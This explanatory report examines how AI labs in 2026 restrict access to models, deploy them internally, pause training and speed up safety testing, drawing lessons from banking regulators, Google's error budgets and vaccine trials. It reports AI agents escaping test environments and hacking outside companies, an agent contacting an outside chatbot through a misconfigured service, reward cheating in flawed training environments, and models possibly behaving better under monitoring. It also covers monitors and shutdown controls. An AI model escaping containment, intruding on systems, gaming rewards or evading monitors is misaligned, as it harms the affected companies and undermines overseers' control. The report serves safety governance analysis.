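The best-known study of the sandbox, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, measures how the firms fared. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues first published it through the Bank for International Settlements in 2020. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any rose by about half. In a later version, they also found that firms were more likely to survive as a result of entering. Because the FCA chooses promising firms, simply comparing them with other start-ups would be unfair, so the researchers compared early entrants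 with firms that the FCA admitted in later rounds.

Neither funding nor survival measures consumer safety. A firm could raise money and survive for years while selling a product its customers misunderstood. Investors may also have treated admission as a sign of official approval, although the FCA had approved only a limited test. To learn whether the sandbox protects consumers, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and compensation claims between products that went through it and similar products that did not.

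### Restricted AI models in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company limited access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A general release would have given attackers the same help as everyone else, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

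Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It intended to develop better safeguards and then release other models of similar ability. Nine weeks later, it released Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.

The delay was useful mainly because it gave the partners time to repair their software. They could also tell Anthropic how well the model worked in practice. But they could provide little evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold against criminals, because they were given the model for defensive work and had little reason to attack it.

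Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index on 28 October. Three weeks later Google released its close successor, Gemini 4 Neon. When the next model follows so soon, lessons from the restricted model are useful only if they also hold for the next one and Google can apply them in time. Assuming that they hold is another equivalence claim.

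OpenAI also reserves some more capable tools for vetted specialists, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. Unlike a staged release, these programmes do not have to open to everyone later. Vetting keeps out many of the people most likely to cause harm on purpose, but it protects less against harm from the model's own behaviour.

### Staff as the first users

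An AI model's first users usually work for the lab that made it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview dates the start of wider internal use to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the partners got access. According to The Decoder, the company surveyed 130 employees in March about how much the model had increased their output, and their median estimate was fourfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic staff informally estimated the gain from internal models at about twelvefold. Such estimates are unreliable, but they suggest that staff relied heavily on models the public could not use.

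Outside testers may finish testing a model after a company's staff have started using it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked AI companies whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said outsiders had finished testing for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before deployment, while another said its external tests had finished afterwards.

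METR's November study of Anthropic charted both public and internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models contradict the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Readers can make that argument if they look only at the public models. The chart is better evidence that public models lag behind internal ones than of how long the lag lasts.

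Other dates show roughly how long the lag lasts. Partners waited six weeks for Mythos Preview. The lag may have been longer for Mythos 5.2, since METR had seen an early version almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic had no plans to release its internal Model 2. By the time outsiders can study a model, the lab may already be using a stronger one to build its successor.

### What the labs check before staff get a model

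OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news article summarising the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do. When staff start using a model in their ordinary work, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk.

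Before that change, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction. In others, OpenAI replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave. Replaying the same records with the previous model would give OpenAI something like the comparison group in a canary release. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public. By default, staff who use Codex must also use a system that judges potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

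OpenAI also has a kind of rollback. A central control system for research work can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this does not help much if people take hours to decide whether to give the order. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

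OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its safeguard requirements on how dangerous a model is. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at "Critical", the top level, needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Before staff began using Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. One day is enough for automated tests and a quick discussion of the results, but it leaves little time to improve a test and rerun it. Anthropic therefore depends a good deal on what its monitors detect once staff are using a model.

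That monitoring can produce a lot of evidence. Suppose staff run 300,000 agent tasks in six weeks, and nobody finds an attempt to send confidential data outside the company. The rate of such attempts is then probably below one in 100,000, if the monitors would have caught them. But if users run ten million tasks a day after release, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 100 attempts a day. The estimate is also unreliable if models behave better when they recognise a monitor, or hide what they are doing.

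### Tests with the safeguards off

In September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs often run their most powerful models without important safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes Chan as saying that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not identify a particular one.

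In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully. Anthropic's models also broke into three companies' systems during tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had run them without the monitoring and filters it uses for public versions.

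The incidents show that when a lab turns off the filters for such a test, safety depends on the test's isolation, which failed at both companies. Gioino also reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing. The incidents do not prove that staff use models without safeguards in their everyday work, since labs have a good reason to remove filters during these tests.

OpenAI published its account of internal safeguards seven weeks after Chan spoke, so his criticism may no longer apply to its practice. He also argued that the evaluations labs publish before release may not represent how they have used their models. That objection still applies when a model has spent weeks with wider access and different safeguards than the public version.

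### Whether it is cautious to keep a model inside

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted training to stop.

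Restricting a model to internal use reduces some dangers. A lab knows who its employees are, can record everything they do with the model and can withdraw it without breaking a customer's product. Criminals cannot simply buy access. When a model's main danger is misuse by hostile users, internal use is clearly more cautious than public release, provided the lab can protect the model from theft.

People often apply this reasoning to every danger because they are used to thinking about consumer products. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* gives the example of a car with a faulty brake line, which poses little risk to the public until it is on a public road. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) likewise says that testing before release suits products whose main risk is to the consumer.

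An AI model can cause harm while it is still in the laboratory. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a check just before public release would not have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that a misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself inside a lab or interfere with the training of its successor. Both are easier for a model with access to the lab's code and infrastructure than for one that answers the public's questions.

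A few internal users can also account for a lot of use. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, which few customers could afford to do. The number of people with access is therefore a poor measure of exposure. A lab would do better to count its models' actions and track which systems they can reach.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility began in training. An internal stage is cautious if the lab checks the model before staff use it, limits what it can reach and has decided in advance when to stop. Without these precautions, the lab mostly avoids risks from outside users while taking on others that the public cannot see.

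OpenAI has started to let outsiders examine this stage. It announced pilots with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In one pilot, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models try to undermine human control during internal deployment, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

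Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks of access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the agreement bars the lab from publishing results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

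## Holding back development until the checks are done

A hold stops work until certain checks are complete, whereas restricting who gets a product does not delay the next version. A hold is defined by what triggers it, which work it covers, who can impose it and what ends it. A company that promises only to "slow down if things get dangerous" has specified none of these, so nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

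### Google's error budget

Some software teams stop releases under a rule they agreed on in advance. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's rule. Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep a service running would rather leave it alone, because about 70% of Google's outages come from changes to a live system. The two groups therefore agree on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. Developers can release as they please while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, they stop releasing features until the service meets the target again.

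Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and has to meet the 99.9% target over any four weeks. Four weeks are 672 hours, so the budget is 672,000 failures. Normally 500 requests fail each hour, which uses half of it. Then a faulty release makes 200,000 requests fail in each of two hours. The four-week total becomes

670 × 500 + 2 × 200,000 = 735,000

which is 63,000 over budget. If the engineers change nothing, the total stays there until the two bad hours drop out of the four-week window, so the freeze lasts four weeks. If they use the freeze to repair old faults and cut ordinary failures to 300 an hour, the total falls by 200 every hour. Releases can then resume after 315 hours, or about 13 days.

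Engineers can shorten this hold by improving the service, but not by arguing that a launch is important. Google's published example policy exempts urgent repairs and security fixes, because blocking them would make things worse. It also names the executive who settles disputes.

The rule works because failed requests are frequent, fairly harmless and easy to count. An organisation that fears a single disaster can't wait for several to happen before it pauses development, so it has to count something that comes earlier. A lab could, for example, refuse to train a new model while more than three serious questions about the last one remained open. It would have to define "serious" beforehand, because staff under pressure would otherwise classify fewer and fewer questions that way.

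### Three banks that had to slow down

A few weeks without new features cost Google little. For a young bank, new customers may be the whole business plan.

Starling, a British app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found serious weaknesses in its defences against financial crime. That September, Starling agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers until it had fixed these weaknesses. According to the FCA's 2024 notice, Starling had opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 such customers by November 2023. The FCA fined it almost £29 million, partly for these breaches and partly because its software had checked customers against only a fraction of the list of people under financial sanctions.

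Monzo, a rival, grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to 5.8 million in 2022. It accepted a similar restriction in August 2020, but by June 2022 it had taken on more than 34,000 high-risk customers in breach of it. The FCA's 2025 notice describes checks so poor that some customers gave famous London landmarks as their home address. The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million for the breaches and for failings from before the restriction.

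The fines don't prove that either bank meant to defy the regulator. The restriction itself was flawed, because a bank can refuse high-risk customers only if it can recognise them, and the FCA had imposed the restriction because these banks were bad at that. Most of their growth could also continue, since ordinary customers could still join. Starling didn't pay its fine until three years after accepting the restriction, and the fine was about a tenth of its pre-tax profit for the year to March 2024.

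Germany's regulator, BaFin, set a cruder limit for the app-based bank N26. From November 2021, the bank could take on no more than 50,000 new customers a month, less than a third of its reported earlier pace. N26 had to turn away many harmless people, but it could comply without judging anyone's risk, and BaFin could check compliance by counting new customers. BaFin also appointed a monitor to follow the bank's progress. BaFin lifted the cap in June 2024, after N26 had spent heavily on staff and systems to detect money laundering. Weeks earlier, it had fined the bank €9.2 million because N26 was late in reporting suspicious transactions in 2022.

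N26's hold lasted 31 months despite strong commercial pressure. An outside party had set a numerical limit, monitored the repairs and decided when they were good enough.

### How OpenAI slowed down in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach the company disclosed in July 2026. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, but the company had not understood its significance.

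OpenAI paused some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned the pause by 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), although the details came later.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this top level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before its tests were conclusive, the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

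The scope of the earlier pause became clear on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that other research and product work continued.

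The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after that announcement, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed the restart on 1 September and confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

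OpenAI had named the kind of evidence it wanted before restarting the large run, but it had not named a pass mark. In its September statement, it said only that new safety and security requirements were in place, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned what it needed in those ten days or settled for less. It published encouraging test results for Astra, but the large run was for future versions of the model. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that set its obligations at the Critical level.

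According to Forlini, that framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model became Critical. It paused the work that lacked the required safeguards, but some Astra training and evaluation continued under the stricter rules. This is consistent with the framework if it requires safeguards during development, but it would have disappointed people who expected all work on the model to stop.

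OpenAI also added a much smaller hold to its daily work. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they now page the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, in June, before this rule, on-call staff looked into an alert about the agents' activity and let the evaluation continue.

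The rule has a trigger, a time limit and a default, so it is the closest thing at either lab to Google's error budget. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. Either that alert fell outside the rule or staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic took a different position in its Risk Report, published on 14 August between OpenAI's announcements. It said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Seventeen days later, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had slowed some work.

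After its own models' break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its in-house tests too. For several weeks, it also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Meanwhile, it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained suspended pending a manual review or a better monitor.

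The two statements are compatible, because a company can suspend risky training tasks without pausing a model. But someone who read only the first would not have guessed that Anthropic had suspended any training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out the contrast and noted that neither lab was stopping.

Anthropic's other hold that year came in April, before the incidents. The company had been producing training environments faster than it could check them. A badly built environment can teach a model to cheat, for instance when the task is impossible but a trick still earns the reward. For about a month, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it was using, and it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each one had to be repaired and pass the new review before it returned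 to training.

Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments it knew to be flawed, to find out what unchecked environments can do. In simulations, the model was prepared to break out of its test system and attack other companies' infrastructure. Several of Anthropic's public models and the same model before this training behaved much better. The experiment is good evidence that checking environments matters, but it can't show how much harm the ordinary mix of environments would have done, because Anthropic used only flawed ones.

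Some faults remained after the freeze. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the July incidents. A hold gives reviewers time, but they can still misjudge what they find.

| Hold | What triggered it | What it covered | Who imposed it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget | More failures than agreed | New features | Google's teams, by a rule set in advance | Failures back under the limit |
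| N26 | Weak controls on money laundering | More than 50,000 new customers a month | BaFin | BaFin accepted the repairs |
| Anthropic, April | Environments outpacing checks | Changes to training environments | Anthropic | A rebuilt review process |
| OpenAI, two weeks | The Hugging Face incident | Some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, large run | The incident and doubts about Astra | The largest planned run | OpenAI | OpenAI judged its new requirements met |

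Both labs wanted to resume, and each decided for itself when it could. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

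The US government also held back models that summer. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a process with few rules and little transparency. As with N26, an outside authority enforced these holds, but companies could not know beforehand what would trigger or end one.

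### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once committed to pausing training or delaying release if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. It made this commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which set out the levels and the safeguards each one required.

The policy always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

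Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned several stricter ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop hackers working for a government from stealing a model. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously started from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

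People disagree about how much of a promise this broke. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an Anthropic researcher who had earlier scolded a critic for doubting that the pause conditions were clear. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalled its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. But he also considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company to account for having made the promise.

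### Why a lab might refuse to pause alone

Anthropic justified the change on the assumption that a lab which pauses alone will fall behind its competitors. New models arrive every few weeks, so a lab that stopped for a year would return with an outdated product and less money. Anthropic expects the lab would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The argument also depends on rivals continuing development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If those companies are also less careful, the pause would let them take the lead.

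Anthropic concludes from these two premises that the total risk does not fall. It warns in its policy that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe", a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

That conclusion depends on the danger in question. Let *s* be the amount by which a pause reduces the risk from the lab's own models, and *d* the amount by which it raises the risk from everyone else's. The pause makes the world safer when

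*s* > *d*

If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, *s* is close to zero and Anthropic's argument is strong. If the danger is that the lab's own agents will break out of its test systems, a pause removes that danger for as long as it lasts. A rival might have a similar accident, but it could have had one without the pause. In that case, the pause makes things worse only if it leads rivals to hurry or gives them a lead they use badly.

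Karnofsky's defence goes beyond competition. He argues that a lab will lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might look alarmist and make its later warnings easier to dismiss.

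He also thinks the old commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Because a finding of danger would have halted the company's main business, its staff were under great pressure not to make one. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not believe they reached unreasonable conclusions. This is a serious objection to any hold whose trigger depends on the judgement of the people it would stop. Google's teams avoid much of the problem by counting failures, and BaFin avoided it by making the decision for N26. Anthropic instead weakened the consequence of a finding of danger, though it could have tried letting someone else make the judgement.

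Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, but he objects to promising one in advance because nobody can yet describe precisely enough the circumstances that would justify it.

### Replies to the competitive argument

Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still see a loss in the change of policy. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and might have brought in regulators. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because it would have hurt the company, and it might have moved others to act. They expect a much weaker reaction if a company instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead.

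They also pointed out that, by its own argument, Anthropic should do more than drop the promise. If only collective action can keep the risk low, the company should campaign hard for regulation, and they thought it had not done enough. It could also have made less demanding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a very capable model. On balance they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep, but they worried that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

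Mowshowitz raises a different objection. The old escape clause applied when another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, so Anthropic would add little to a danger that already existed. Under the new policy, as he reads it, Anthropic may cross the threshold first. If it does, it can't very well argue that another developer had already created the danger. He also expects the change to leave other labs less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

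### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

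The letter accepts the main premise of the competitive argument, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks for a way out of that pressure. It does not ask any company to slow down now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one count, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. It is therefore better evidence of what senior researchers think than of opinion across the companies.

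Some critics wanted the letter to go further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought it understated the danger. He objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to this year's security failures or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and had allowed more people to sign.

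Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped. Labs in that position would welcome an agreement they could verify. Karnofsky doubts that this description fits, because he thinks some companies would rather race than see everyone slow down. If he is right, verification would not be enough, and governments would have to compel unwilling companies to slow down.

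The labs could also try to coordinate without waiting for the federal government. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers pause together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development after such a finding. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. But competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law, a problem one of the OpenAI signatories raised.

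### How the argument fared in August

OpenAI's partial, two-week pause is a small test of the claim that a lab loses ground when it slows down. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace. But when Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), which would mean the company was still at the front after the pause.

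Rivals did carry on. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*), two days before Astra. But Anthropic also says that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to investigate its own tests. It found three incidents, and its pauses followed. Information about an accident changed Anthropic's behaviour, and publishing that information was far easier for OpenAI than stopping work for a year.

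It is harder to tell whether the total risk fell. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra may have recognised the test, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause does not explain all of the improvement. The new monitoring resulted more clearly from the slowdown. OpenAI had needed about two months to understand the first unauthorised activity, but in September it noticed the agent within 15 minutes. The monitoring lowers a risk from OpenAI's own models whatever its competitors do.

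None of this fully tests the competitive argument, which is about long pauses. Karnofsky thought that meeting the strictest requirements of Anthropic's old policy could have meant stopping for years. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make even a pause of a few months hard to explain to investors. N26 kept its cap for 31 months because BaFin required it to, and no leading AI lab has yet announced a hold nearly that long.

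## Making the checks themselves faster

Besides delaying a product to allow time for the checks, an organisation can try to finish the same checks sooner without accepting weaker evidence. It can run steps in parallel, start before the product is final, run only the tests most likely to find a fault, or automate some of the work.

### How vaccine developers overlapped their trials in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised two vaccines against it that December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

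Moderna, an American company, gave the first dose in its small first trial on 16 March. It began a second trial, with 600 people, at the end of May, having announced only early results from the first. A final trial with 30,000 people began on 27 July, while the second was still running. Companies normally finish each trial and study the results before they pay for the next, because most candidate vaccines fail and the last trial costs by far the most.

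Manufacturers also made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In August 2020 the US government agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, four months before regulators authorised the vaccine. Some of these bets failed. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland, but cancelled the order that December because the vaccine caused false positive results in HIV tests.

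Regulators started early as well. The European Medicines Agency began reading laboratory data on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in October, eight weeks before the companies formally applied. It recommended approval three weeks after the application.

The steps that depended on people's bodies kept their full length. Moderna's volunteers waited four weeks between doses. The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The final trial also had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the disease:

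months needed = cases needed / (people given placebo × monthly rate of illness)

A trial that needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo takes one month if 1% of them fall ill each month, and ten months if 0.1% do. The severe outbreaks of late 2020 shortened this wait, but they were outside any manager's control.

The developers and governments saved most of the other time by risking money on trials and factories that would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed. The trials still missed a rare heart inflammation that later appeared mainly in young men, but a slower series of trials with the same number of volunteers would have missed it too.

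### How Facebook picks which tests to run

Software tests can run in seconds, but a company may have many thousands of them. At Facebook, engineers changed the code so often that running every relevant test on every change was no longer feasible. Machalica and colleagues (2018) trained a program on a large record of past changes and test results to pick which tests to run for each change.

The program estimates how likely each test is to fail. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration*, a later paper on the same problem, lists the information the program uses, including the test's past results, how many people have worked on the changed files and how often those files change. The program also considers how many steps separate the changed files from the test on a map of the software's dependencies.

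Facebook's *Predictive test selection* reports that the company was running only a third of the tests that depended, directly or indirectly, on the changed code. The method halved the cost of the computers that run the tests, and developers still learned of more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

The system catches a larger share of faulty changes than of failed tests because one fault often breaks several tests, and running any one of them is enough to catch it. If the system had a 95% chance of picking each failing test, independently of the others, it would miss 1 in 20 faults that broke a single test, but only 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) that broke three. The choices are not really independent, but the example shows how much the system relies on overlapping tests.

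Selecting tests this way is valid only if the company can measure which failures the selection misses. It can run the full set on a sample of changes and count the failures the shorter list would have missed. Without such a sample, a team that finds fewer faults cannot tell whether its code has improved or the program has stopped selecting the tests that would fail.

The record of past failures also has to be reliable, but some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that flaky tests caused up to 84% of the switches from pass to fail at Google. Many companies also keep test results for only a week or two, which is too short to train such a program.

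Jungwirth and colleagues trained their test-ordering program on which tests and code developers had changed together. On three large projects, including one at BMW, it detected failures nearly as well as programs trained on past failures. It averaged 0.88 on a scale that rewards finding faults early, meaning the tests that exposed a fault came roughly an eighth of the way down the list. But the researchers still needed a record of real failures to check that the method worked.

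### Which methods suit tests for dangerous capabilities

AI labs can easily run different tests in parallel. Suppose automated tests take a week, expert red teaming three weeks, an uplift trial five, and interpreting all the results another week. These steps take ten weeks if the lab does them one after another, but six if it runs the tests side by side. If it also starts the red teaming and the uplift trial on an early checkpoint, up to four weeks before training ends, it has only two weeks of work left after training.

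As with the vaccines, the lab would be risking money, because it might pay for an uplift trial and then learn from a cheap automated test that the model was too weak to need one. A leading lab can afford this, but the same few virologists can't take part in two exercises in the same week.

Starting early is harder for a lab than it was for Moderna, because the lab keeps training its model after the first tests. The early results apply to the finished model only if it is similar enough to the version tested. The lab can support that claim by repeating a small part of each exercise on the final model.

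Running only the tests most likely to find a problem is riskier. A lab can safely drop a benchmark if experience with earlier models shows that another one predicts its result. Facebook compared a short list of tests with its full list, which it could treat as a good guide to whether a change was faulty. A lab can make the same comparison, but its full list may miss a dangerous ability, and there is no set of past catastrophes to check it against. There are also few models, so even a sound comparison would rest on a few dozen cases.

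Automation saves the most time where a computer can grade the answers, because a lab can then run the whole test suite overnight on every checkpoint. But running a test faster doesn't help once the model has reached the top of its scale. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report said that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", which made the company less confident in its assessment of automated research.

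AI could in principle help by writing harder tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, labs can automate much of the work of running tests, but they still depend on people to invent good ones and to judge answers when there is no answer key.

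### Evaluators who work inside the lab

Outside evaluators have usually arrived shortly before release and left a week or two later. An embedded evaluator works inside the company throughout development, with access much like an employee's. The evaluator can start before the model is final and spend less time on setup. A team that needs three days to connect its tools will spend 15 days on this over five separate evaluations, while an embedded team might do it once.

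Embedded evaluators can also examine what a test of the finished model would miss, including behaviour that arises early in development, as it did before the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research points out that many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

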